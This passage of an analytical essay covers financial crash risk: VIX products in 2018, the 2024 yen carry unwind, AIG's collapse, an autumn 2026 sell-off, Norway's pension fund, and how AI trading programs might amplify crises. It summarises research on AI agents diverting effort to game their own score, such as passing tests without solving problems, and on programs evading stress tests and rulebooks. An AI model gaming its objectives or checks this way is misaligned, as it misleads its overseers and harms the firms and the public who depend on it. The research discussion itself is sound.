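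This buying can trigger more buying. Suppose such products have combined assets of $3 billion, and each $1 billion of buying raises futures prices by 10 percentage points. If bad news raises prices by 20%, the products must buy $1.2 billion, which adds 12 points. They must then buy another $720 million, which adds 7.2 points, and so on, for a total rise of 50%. With assets of $4 billion, the same news would double the price and wipe out every product that had bet against volatility.

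On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4.1% and the VIX rose from 17 to 37. Sushko and Turner described the loop in an article for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Other traders knew that the products would have to buy after the stock market closed, and began bidding up futures about half an hour before. At 4:08 pm, futures equal to roughly a quarter of the market changed hands in one minute. XIV, one of the largest products, lost about 96% of its value that day, and its issuer, Credit Suisse, shut it down.

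The buying hurt people who had never owned these products. Firms that sold VIX futures to the products could protect themselves by betting against the S&P 500, which pushes share prices down. LJM's funds had to buy back their index options while volatility was getting more expensive. But the damage was fairly contained. The heaviest futures buying came after the stock exchanges had closed, so it cannot explain the whole fall in shares that day, and the S&P 500 reached a new high by August.

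### Many sellers in the same trade

A trader who could safely exit a position if no one else held it may be unable to exit when many others hold it too. In July 2024, investors could borrow yen at an interest rate close to zero and earn over 5% a year in dollars. Speculators' bets against the yen in futures markets had reached their highest level since 2007.

Suppose a fund with capital of 10 borrows yen worth 90 and holds dollar assets of 100. If the yen rises by 3%, the debt grows to 92.7 and the capital shrinks to 7.3. To bring its assets back to ten times its capital, the fund must sell 27 of its 100 in assets and use the money to buy yen. One fund can do this without moving the market, but if hundreds do it in the same week, they raise the yen further, which increases the debt of everyone who still owes yen.

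On 31 July the Bank of Japan raised its interest rate to 0.25%, and two days later a weak American jobs report made lower dollar rates more likely. By 5 August the yen had risen by about 14% from its low in July, enough to bankrupt the fund in the example. A trader without leverage would have lost a little over two years of carry. Japan's Nikkei 225 share index fell by 12.4% that day, its largest one-day fall since October 1987, partly because funds that owed yen were selling whatever assets they could.

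Economists at the BIS estimated the yen carry trade at very roughly $250 billion, but acknowledged that much of it was hard to see. A lender who checked one fund's borrowing could not have known how many other funds would sell at the same time. The Nikkei rebounded by about 10% the next day, and a deputy governor of the Bank of Japan soon said the bank would not raise rates while markets were unstable. That reassurance may have helped keep the episode short.

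### Protection that fails with its seller

The American insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, in which the seller covers a buyer's losses if a loan or bond defaults. At the end of 2007, its swaps covered $527 billion of debt, including nearly $80 billion of securities backed largely by home loans. AIG collected a small, steady premium, and its managers thought a serious loss was almost impossible.

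Buyers of $379 billion of this protection, mostly European banks, wanted it mainly to reduce the capital that regulators required. Suppose a bank has to hold capital of 8 against a loan of 100, but only 1.6 if a highly rated firm guarantees the loan. The guarantee lets the bank lend five times as much with the same capital. If the guarantor fails, the bank suddenly needs another 6.4 of capital for each loan, which can weaken it even if every borrower is still paying.

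AIG could run short of cash even if borrowers did not default, because the buyers of its protection demanded collateral as the home-loan securities fell in price. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers failed, the main rating agencies downgraded AIG, which entitled the buyers to more collateral. AIG had also lent out securities in return for cash and invested much of that cash in mortgage bonds. The firms that had borrowed the securities now wanted their cash back. AIG could not meet all these demands.

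A fire insurer with customers in many cities can pay for one burnt house out of the premiums on the others. AIG had sold protection against losses that would arrive together, when its own investments were also falling, so the protection was least reliable when buyers most needed it.

### What a rescue leaves with taxpayers

On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of just under 80%. The government's commitments eventually reached about $182 billion. Part of the rescue ended swaps AIG had sold on mortgage securities with a face value of $62 billion. The buyers kept $35 billion of collateral already received and got another $27 billion, so they recovered the full face value.

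Expecting such a rescue can make a bad trade profitable for both sides. Suppose a seller with capital of 50 covers a loss of 500 that has a 1% chance of happening. The expected payout is 5, but the seller cannot lose more than 50, so its own expected cost is 0.5. Buyers who see this would normally pay very little for the cover. If they expect the government to pay the rest, they may pay the full 5. The seller then makes 4.5 on average, and taxpayers lose 4.5.

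The Treasury later reported that the government had recovered $22.7 billion more than it spent on AIG. This does not show that taxpayers were paid enough for the risk, because one good outcome is as weak a basis for judging this trade as three calm years are for judging a put seller. Taxpayers had protected AIG's customers for years without receiving a premium, and the final profit depended on markets recovering.

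In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned of hidden tail risk in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* He argued that managers who compete on returns are tempted to take risks that pay well in most years and that investors cannot easily see. His examples included insurers and pension funds that sold guarantees against companies defaulting. Managers also have a reason to copy one another, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else does not look especially bad. Together, these incentives can lead many firms to hold the same hidden risk.

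A firm that ranks trading programs by their past returns recreates the first of these incentives. If its rivals train their programs on the same price history, the firms could all end up with the same risk without copying one another.

### How tail selling can steady a market

Rajan's audience was not convinced. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise largely misguided. He compared financial innovation to better transport, which can make accidents worse while leaving people much better off overall. AIG's collapse three years later made Rajan's warning look prescient, but Summers had a point about the benefits of financial innovation.

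If one seller with capital of 50 has promised to pay 60 in a crash, the crash bankrupts the seller and leaves the buyer 10 short. If 60 sellers with the same capital have each promised to pay 1, each loses 2% of its capital and the buyer receives everything. Competition among more sellers also lowers the premium, so people who need protection can afford more of it. This may partly explain why the premium on index options has fallen since about 2010.

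Put sellers can also steady prices through the dealers who buy from them. A dealer who owns a put with a delta of −0.5 hedges by holding half a unit of the index. If the index falls and the delta moves to −0.6, the dealer buys another tenth of a unit. After a rise, the dealer sells. A dealer who has sold puts must do the opposite, selling as the index falls. So when a pension fund with plenty of cash sells puts to a dealer, the dealer's hedging may cushion a fall it would otherwise have deepened.

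This works only if the seller can keep its position open as the market falls. A fund that has set aside enough cash to cover its largest possible payout never has to buy back the puts it sold early. When a seller does have to buy them back, the dealer no longer needs its hedge and sells it, which adds to the fall.

Sellers of crash risk can fail even without debt. The products that failed in February 2018 had not borrowed to make their bet, but they were short VIX futures, whose price could nearly double in a day. A large number of sellers is also insufficient protection if they would all exit at the same price. The favourable case therefore requires sellers who can cover their losses in full and who would exit for different reasons. AIG and the yen traders of 2024 each failed to meet at least one of these requirements.

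### What learned strategies could change

Recent research on AI and financial crises consists mostly of models, with few measurements of how trading programs behave. The models can show how these programs could make a crisis worse, but not how likely that is.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models investors who must decide whether to stay in a market or run. Staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. The system's resilience, θ, is the share of investors who can leave before a crisis begins. Suppose c is 4 and b is 10. An investor at the tipping point thinks any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to run. If θ is 0.4, the system has a 40% chance of surviving, so staying earns 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 0 on average, and everyone runs if θ is any lower.

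Speed changes this tipping point. Suppose the investors are all human and only 70% of those who try to leave manage it in time. Even if everyone runs, only 70% get out, so the tipping point is lower, at 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If half the investors are programs that always get out, 85% can leave and the tipping point rises to 0.34. A system with resilience of 0.30 would survive with only humans in the market, but not with the mixture. In general,

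θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ],

where μ is the share of programs and p is a human's chance of getting out.

Better information leaves the tipping point where it was but makes behaviour on each side of it more uniform. Fewer investors run when the system is sound, and more run when it is not. Shared information is more dangerous because, if everyone relies heavily on the same signal, the same conditions can lead to either a run or calm, depending on what investors expect others to do. Danielsson and Uthemann think trading programs are prone to this because they often learn from the same vendors' data and use similar designs.

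They conclude that AI will probably make ordinary days calmer and extreme events worse. If they are right, an optimiser trained on the calmer price history would be more likely to sell crash protection, because selling would look safer. The formula does not measure any of these effects, and the values in the example are invented.

Market prices might limit the problem, because the premium falls as more programs sell puts, and selling becomes less attractive. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies a similar restraint in a model of the whole economy. Pinter works at the BIS but writes in a personal capacity. The model includes no trading. In it, a firm's AI agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its own score, such as passing a test without solving the problem.

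When agents everywhere divert capacity from useful work, firms need fewer workers to complement the useful work that remains, so wages fall. Lower wages make each additional unit of useful work more profitable. Because the agent's objective also includes profit, it diverts less than it otherwise would.

A loss that hits everyone weakens this restraint. In the model, diversion raises the chance q of a disaster that leaves firms with only a fraction ρ of their income, but the agent keeps its score. The agent diverts capacity b until

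(1 − q + ρq) × marginal profit = ψ/(b₀ + b),

where the right-hand side is what one more unit of diversion adds to the score, and ψ and b₀ are constants. Take ψ = 10, b₀ = 1 and a marginal profit of 2. With no risk of disaster, the agent diverts 4 units. With a 20% chance of losing half of all income, the bracket falls to 0.9 and the agent diverts about 4.6. Marginal profit would have to rise by about a tenth to undo the increase.

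More diversion makes the disaster more likely, which encourages further diversion, so the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked several AI models to suggest realistic values, and their central suggestions gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. Those suggestions are informed guesses, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

The same weakness would affect a put-selling program whose score leaves out the crash. Suppose competition cuts the monthly premium from 1 to 0.3 while the loss stays at 60. The true average falls to about −0.3, so a seller who accounts for the crash would stop. But in a history without a crash, the program still scores +0.3 every month, so it keeps selling.

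Checking each program separately may not help much. Suppose 100 programs each sell one unit of an asset, and each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01. A program that sells alone loses 0.01, but if all 100 sell together, the price falls by 1 and each loses 1. An auditor who tested them one at a time would underestimate each program's loss by a factor of 100.

Aldridge (2026), in *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies*, tried to quantify this problem. The proposed audit needs only a program's trades and market prices, and measures whether the program tends to buy as prices rise, which uses up liquidity, or as they fall, which supplies it. For N similar programs, Aldridge multiplies the total cost by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the share of their behaviour that comes from a common cause. With 100 programs, the multiplier is about 28 when ρ is 0.27 and about 61 when it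 is 0.61.

Those two values come from data on American shares, in ordinary years and in the spring of 2020, but they measure how closely individual stocks followed the market, and nobody observed 100 AI programs. The proof also has a gap, because Aldridge defines the total cost as the sum of each program's own costs, which leaves out the extra costs that programs impose on one another. The multiplier is better read as an assumption about those extra costs, though the example of 100 sellers shows why they could be large.

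The audit has had one real test. Aldridge trained a small neural network on past share prices and found, from its trades alone, that the network used up liquidity. A tail seller might get a more flattering result. A program that uses shares to imitate a written put buys as the price falls, so by the audit's simplest definition it would supply liquidity until a margin call forced it to sell.

Programs built on one underlying AI model could also share a flaw. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve but do not write on its behalf, show mathematically that adding more agents does not reduce this risk. If 100 agents each have a separate 1% chance of failing, one fails on average and a widespread failure is practically impossible. If they share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing, the average is still one, but all 100 fail together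 when the flaw appears. Their numbers are also illustrative.

The five speculating networks in the Montreal hedging experiment provide a little direct evidence that learned strategies can converge. However, they shared the same simulated market and borrowing cap, and real firms differ much more.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Protection against a fall in American shares was cheap before the market turned. Zhang reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that, according to the trading firm Citadel Securities, one-month protection on the S&P 500 cost less in late August than at any time since December 2024. In the same month, Bartholomew (2026) reported concern in *Options vanna positioning echoes 2024 vol spike, banks warn* that an extreme position in options could make volatility react more strongly to a fall in shares.

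Shares fell in October and November. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% on one day in early November and the Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%, its worst day since March 2020, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. The VIX jumped from 16.61 to 28.18 in one day that month (Tiarsmith, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*, 2026). A seller of a one-month option struck at the current market level would have had to pay about 70% more to buy it back, before counting any fall in shares. The VIX later rose by 86% in one week, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *VIX just posted its 4th biggest weekly spike ever, up 86%* (2026). It fell by 12 points the week after, largely because shares rallied, according to Traders Magazine's *VOL REPORT* (2026).

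Sellers who had to close their positions on the worst days probably lost heavily, while those who could wait may have done much better. The clearest published results concern dispersion trades, in which a fund sells options on an index and buys options on the index's individual stocks. The fund profits if the stocks move a lot but in different directions. The trade is only partly a bet against volatility, and its main danger is that stocks start to move together. If every stock has volatility of 40% and the correlation between them is 0.1, a broad index has volatility of about 13%. If the correlation rises to 0.5 and each stock's volatility stays the same, the index's volatility rises to about 28%.

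Dispersion trades did badly before the worst of the sell-off and well during part of it. *Tech Earnings Became a Key Test for Hedge Funds’ Struggling Dispersion Trades* (2026) reported on 12 October that some were losing money because individual stocks had become less volatile. *Dispersion trades weather AI selloff, for now* (Bartholomew, 2026) reported that by 6 November one version had gained almost 7% as single-stock volatility surged. Large losses were still possible, though. In Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund chief warns crowded equity dispersion trades risk sharp losses*, a fund manager named Bartlett pointed out that correlations were still well below their historical average and that many funds held the same trade. The article also described a scenario in which one small fund's forced sales set off losses at larger ones.

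Many hedge funds lost money in October for other reasons. Millennium fell by 2.3% and Balyasny by 3.4%, while Citadel's main fund gained 1.7%. Hedgeweek blamed crowded technology holdings, political shocks and trouble in credit markets. Its report mentions a retreat from AI-related investments, meaning shares in companies that profit from AI, but does not attribute the losses to trading by AI programs or to tail selling.

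The largest rule-driven sales came from funds that try to keep their volatility steady. Such a fund might hold all its money in shares when market volatility is 10% and half when it is 20%. These funds had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, published on 25 November. Their rules resemble portfolio insurance, so in effect they were buying crash protection.

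## Who should decide how much crash risk to carry

The funds that sold $400 billion of shares in the autumn of 2026 each followed a rule that somebody had approved, but nobody had to approve their combined sales. Responsibility is also split within single firms, where often one person sets a program's objective, another profits from it and a third pays for a crash.

A simple principle is that whoever would bear the loss should decide how much crash risk to carry, after seeing the whole payoff. That person has the strongest reason to take the loss seriously. They also know how badly they would need the money after a crash, which no one can learn from market prices.

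Taken literally, though, the principle would stop almost all trading. Outsiders who lose money in a crash and receive none of the premium would refuse a trade of any size, even if their loss was small enough for the seller to compensate easily. A more workable version would let people who share in both the gains and the losses choose how much risk to take, while a public authority limits the harm to people who share only in the losses.

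### Five possible decision-makers

The developers know the objective, the training data and the simulator better than anyone. They may decide how much crash risk the client carries without noticing, since one number in the score determined whether the program hedged or speculated in the Montreal experiment. They benefit from a program that tests well, but few of them know whether the client could pay its staff after a crash. If they decided alone, they would probably treat the client's appetite for risk as a technical setting.

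*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) compares making developers legally liable, making the firm that runs the program liable, and dividing liability between them. Developer liability encourages careful design, but the same put-selling program may suit one firm and ruin another. That is a good reason to place most of the responsibility on the firm that runs it.

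Traders know things that aren't in a price history, such as how quickly a broker will demand more collateral and which other funds hold the same position. But traders paid on annual profit earn well in most years and bear little of the loss in a bad one, so they would tend to choose too large a position. A firm could let its traders reduce crash risk without approval but not increase it.

A board of directors knows the firm's capital, its debts and what else would go wrong in a crash. It answers to shareholders, who cannot lose more than the firm's capital. The table shows how this limit affects a firm that has capital of 50 and pays out its gains each month. As before, each unit sold gains 1 in 99% of months and loses L in the other 1%.

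| Position | Shareholders' average | Average for those left unpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit, L = 60 | +0.49 | −0.10 | +0.39 |
| 10 units, L = 60 | +9.4 | −5.5 | +3.9 |
| 10 units, L = 150 | +9.4 | −14.5 | −5.1 |

In the last two rows, shareholders expect the same profit from a good bargain and a terrible one, because the firm fails in a crash either way. A board that served only its shareholders would therefore have no reason to tell the two apart, just as nothing in a crash-free history would train an optimiser to do so. The board's judgement is more reliable when the firm's own capital could cover the whole loss.

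Clients and asset owners bear the losses and receive the gains after fees, and they know their own needs. Their main weakness is that they lack information, as the clients of Structured Alpha and LJM discovered. They may also panic and withdraw after a crash.

Regulators have the best chance of measuring total crash risk because they can require data from many firms. Even so, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) note in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit in 2008. Authorities often keep their data from one another. Regulators also gain little when a sensible risk pays off and are blamed when it does not. This encourages caution, while lobbying pushes them toward allowing more risk. They know too little about each client to choose the client's exposure, but they are the only party to this decision with a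 duty to protect outsiders.

It is therefore best for the client to decide how much crash risk to carry, within limits that a regulator sets. When a well-capitalised firm trades its own money, its board should decide within those limits.

### Norway's government fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, one of the world's largest funds, works roughly this way. It invests the country's oil revenue abroad. The finance ministry, acting for the Norwegian people, chooses a benchmark made up of share and bond indices. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of the central bank, manages the money and may depart from the benchmark within limits. The active return is the difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's.

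The active return averaged 0.03% a month from 1998 to 2007, then turned sharply negative in 2008. *Evaluation of Active Management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund*, a 2009 report for the ministry by Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer, found that exposure to well-known risk factors explained about 70% of the active return. Goetzmann also co-wrote *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*.

One of the factors was the gap between implied and realised volatility, which is what a volatility seller earns. Its partial correlation with the active return, which allows for the other factors, was 0.37 for bonds and 0.28 for shares. There was no significant link with currency carry. A fund can acquire this kind of exposure without selling options, because any asset that does badly in volatile markets has a similar effect.

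Ang and colleagues described the fund's factor exposures as a by-product of choosing individual securities. A learned strategy can similarly acquire tail risk as a by-product of optimizing a score. They thought the exposures suited a fund with a long horizon and no debts, but they recommended that the owner choose them openly by setting the average exposure to each factor and writing it into the benchmark. They also found that the exposures measurable before the crisis, combined with how the factors then performed, largely accounted for the losses of 2008. The ministry could therefore have known roughly how much a crisis would cost, though not when one would come.

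The sums at stake were fairly small, since active management accounted for only 0.9% of the variance of the fund's returns.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance accepted part of the advice. In *Report on the management of the Government Pension Fund in 2009* (2010), it proposed cutting the limit on expected tracking error, the standard deviation of the active return, from 1.5 to 1.0 percentage points a year. It also proposed stronger limits on borrowing and on concentrated positions, and postponed the question of factors for a year.

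In *The Management of the Government Pension Fund in 2010* (2011), the Norwegian Ministry of Finance decided to keep a strategy based on asset classes. Norges Bank had advised the ministry to include only factors with simple, transparent indices that the fund could buy, such as small companies and emerging markets. A council of four advisers, including Ilmanen, thought that few factors, if any, were economically meaningful and lasting. It thought a benchmark built from factors went too far and preferred better measurement and reporting. It also suggested studying whether the fund should sell insurance, including insurance against financial crises.

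Institutional Investor's *Norway Revises PF Management Mandate* reported that new rules from January 2011 required NBIM to set additional limits for risks that tracking error does not capture. For example, a manager might sell crash protection that adds 0.1% to the fund in 99% of months and loses 6% in the rest. The true tracking error is about 2.1% a year, well over the limit, but an estimate from a period without a crash would be close to zero. Ang and colleagues found that the fund had exceeded its limit after 2007, probably because its forecasts relied on past data alone.

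The limit has since risen to 1.25 percentage points, according to NBIM's *Risk management*. In *A Review of Norges Bank's Active Management of the Government Pension Fund*, Dahlquist and Ødegaard (2018) found that the ministry's benchmark still determined almost all of the fund's performance, but they listed factor investing among NBIM's own departures from it. So the owner limits such exposures without choosing each one, which falls short of what Ang and colleagues wanted.

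The owner can at least see estimates of the likely losses. NBIM (2025) publishes stress tests based on past episodes, including losses of 13.3% for the Covid crash and 19.8% for the interest-rate rises of 2022. It also reports CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, at several probabilities. Those calculations use data since January 2007, so they include the 2008 crisis but not the 1987 crash.

A good record could still distract from these figures. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* (2026) reported a ministry estimate that active management had added 400 to 600 billion kroner, or 2% to 3% of the fund. That total does not separate skill from premiums for bearing risk, a distinction Ang and colleagues had tried to draw.

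Norway's arrangement also shows that an owner can be too slow to manage a crisis. Parliament endorses the decisions most important to the fund's risk and leaves operations to NBIM (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *The Government Pension Fund 2025*, 2025). The advisory council had warned that this leaves nobody clearly in charge when the fund needs to change its risk quickly. An owner like this has to decide in calm times how large a loss to accept, but agreeing on that openly makes it easier to keep its investments after a loss. The fund had no debts that forced it to sell in 2008, and it recovered most of that year's losses in 2009.

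### Whether existing rules would catch a learned tail seller

The American rule closest to the problem is Rule 18f-4, which the SEC adopted in 2020 for mutual funds, exchange-traded funds and similar products. A fund that makes more than limited use of derivatives must normally keep its 99% VaR over 20 trading days at or below twice that of a reference portfolio, such as a share index. If no suitable reference exists, the limit is 20% of the fund's net assets. The VaR model must use at least three years of market data.

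That limit could easily miss a learned tail seller. About 70% of three-year histories in the worked example contain no crash, and a trader can lower VaR by selling options that pay out only in the cases VaR excludes. The rule's stress tests are more promising, since they should reveal puts the fund has sold. A fund must run them at least weekly, under a risk manager who reports to the board, but the rule sets no maximum for the loss in a stress test. The rule also does not cover hedge funds, and a fund that imitates a written put using only shares and cash would escape it by holding no derivatives.

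Bank supervisors have approached the problem through model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty model. SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, called for people independent of a model's developers to test it and challenge its assumptions. A good tester would ask why the training data contained no crash. But *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that validating a model once does not suit systems that keep learning. A program could pass in January, retrain on a few calm months, and be selling puts by June. A tester who checks only whether the program maximises profit as designed might approve it even if it does so by selling crash risk.

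In the European Union, a law called MiFID II requires firms that trade by algorithm to maintain risk controls, keep detailed records and notify their regulator, as Aldridge and colleagues summarise. Firms must also test their systems and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These duties mainly guard against a malfunctioning program that floods the market with orders. But a tail seller may trade in small amounts and work exactly as its developers intended, and cancelling its orders would not undo the puts it had already sold. Regulators can ask for a description of the strategy, but that helps only if the firm knows that its program is selling crash risk.

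The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for a list of high-risk uses. In finance, the list covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not trading, so a put-selling program would not have to meet those requirements.

### Adding stability to the reward

Aldridge and colleagues suggest including the market's resilience in the reward used to train a program. In the earlier example, 100 programs each lower a price by 0.01 when they sell. If a program is trained only on its own results, its reward reflects a cost of 0.01, although its sale also costs the other 99 programs a total of 0.99. Charging it the full 1.00 would encourage it to sell less.

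A firm that was alone in adopting this reward would probably earn less than its rivals, so a regulator would have to require every firm to use it. The reward would also fail in the same way as the original score if the training data contained no crisis, because the extra penalty would almost never apply.

The economist Jon Danielsson objects, more basically, that nobody can fully specify in advance what a program should do in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann note that a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and that each crisis differs in detail. Political leaders set priorities while the crisis is happening, and sometimes suspend the law to carry them out. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) describes the worst case as an objective that is unknown beforehand and that a program cannot learn.

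The threat of prison or a lost bonus can deter a firm's managers but not a trading program, which is another reason to hold the firm responsible.

### Limits that need no forecast

A hard limit avoids much of Danielsson's objection because the owner does not have to specify the right behaviour in a crisis. Suppose an owner with capital of 1,000 decides to risk no more than 150 in one crash. The program may sell 2.5 units of protection with L = 60, or one unit with L = 150. The limit prevents one crash from ruining the owner, and nobody has to estimate the chance of a crash to set it, but it does not show whether the protection is sold at a good price.

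Limits can also be gamed. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed rulebook is an unusually good target for a program to optimise against. A program might borrow in a form the rules do not count, or pass a stress test without reducing the underlying risk.

Suppose an index stands at 100 and a board forbids any option position that would lose more than 100 at expiry after a 20% fall. Under this rule, a program could sell any number of puts with a strike of 75. It would owe nothing on them if the index finished at 80, but 15 on each if it finished at 60.

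A limit on the largest possible payout is harder to evade. Each of those puts could cost the seller up to 75, so a limit of 100 would allow only one. If the program also bought a put with a strike of 65 for every put it sold, it could owe at most 10 per pair, so it could sell ten pairs. For a program that trades only shares, like Lo's hypothetical fund, a cap on holdings has a similar effect.

Even good limits will probably need revising. Danielsson and Uthemann recall EURISKO, a program that won a naval war game in the 1980s by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories and eventually told its creator that he and it were no longer welcome.

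### Changing what the market rewards

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* that controlling each program may not be enough if the market makes harmful behaviour profitable. One of their main examples is speed. When an exchange handles orders one at a time, a program can profit by reacting a fraction of a second before the others. Collecting orders over a short interval and matching them together reduces that advantage.

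Matching orders in batches would do little about tail selling, because it earns its income over weeks or months, but collateral rules could do more. An exchange could require sellers to set aside enough cash to cover the largest possible payout, which would prevent forced exits and guarantee that buyers are paid. But the premium in Jurek and Stafford's example would then be only about 0.4% of the seller's cash for the month, so protection would become scarcer or more expensive.

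A tax could charge sellers for the damage to outsiders. If outsiders' expected cost is 0.5 a month, as in the earlier example, the tax should be 0.5 a month. It would turn an average gain of 0.39 into a loss of 0.11 for a seller with L = 60 who knew the odds of a crash, and that seller would stop unless buyers paid more. A program trained on a history without a crash would keep selling, because its monthly gain would fall only from 1 to 0.5.

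A cap on the total would stop that program whatever its score, so it suits learned strategies better than a tax does. But it is hard to find out how large the positions are, as the yen carry trade showed. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own programs to collect anonymised data from many firms, which might help with this. Aldridge and colleagues consider limits on similar strategies, but warn that diversity is hard to define and enforce.

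Some measures against crises could encourage tail selling. Daníelsson suggests that central banks commit to stepping in automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so that programs gain nothing from strategies that need a deeper fall, but he warns that firms could exploit a poorly designed promise. If programs predicted that the central bank would stop any fall at 20%, selling puts with strikes below that level would look like free income, and the public would carry the risk.

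### Approving the payoff

The proposal that best fits the loss-bearer principle would require the owner to approve a program's payoff instead of its track record. This would make the informed-principal test compulsory. Before a program traded, the firm would tell the owner how much the program would lose if the market fell by 10%, 20% or 40%, and the most it could ever lose. The owner would then approve a maximum size or refuse.

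The owner would still have no reliable estimate of how likely a crash is, but would know whether they could survive one. The people who design the simulated crashes should keep them from the developers, because a later version of the program could otherwise learn to pass the test while still carrying the risk.

Solving the problem of one-time validation would require approval to lapse whenever the firm retrained the program. That is practical for a program retrained once a quarter. For one that learns every day, the owner would have to approve its hard limits instead and assume that the program will eventually use all the risk they allow.
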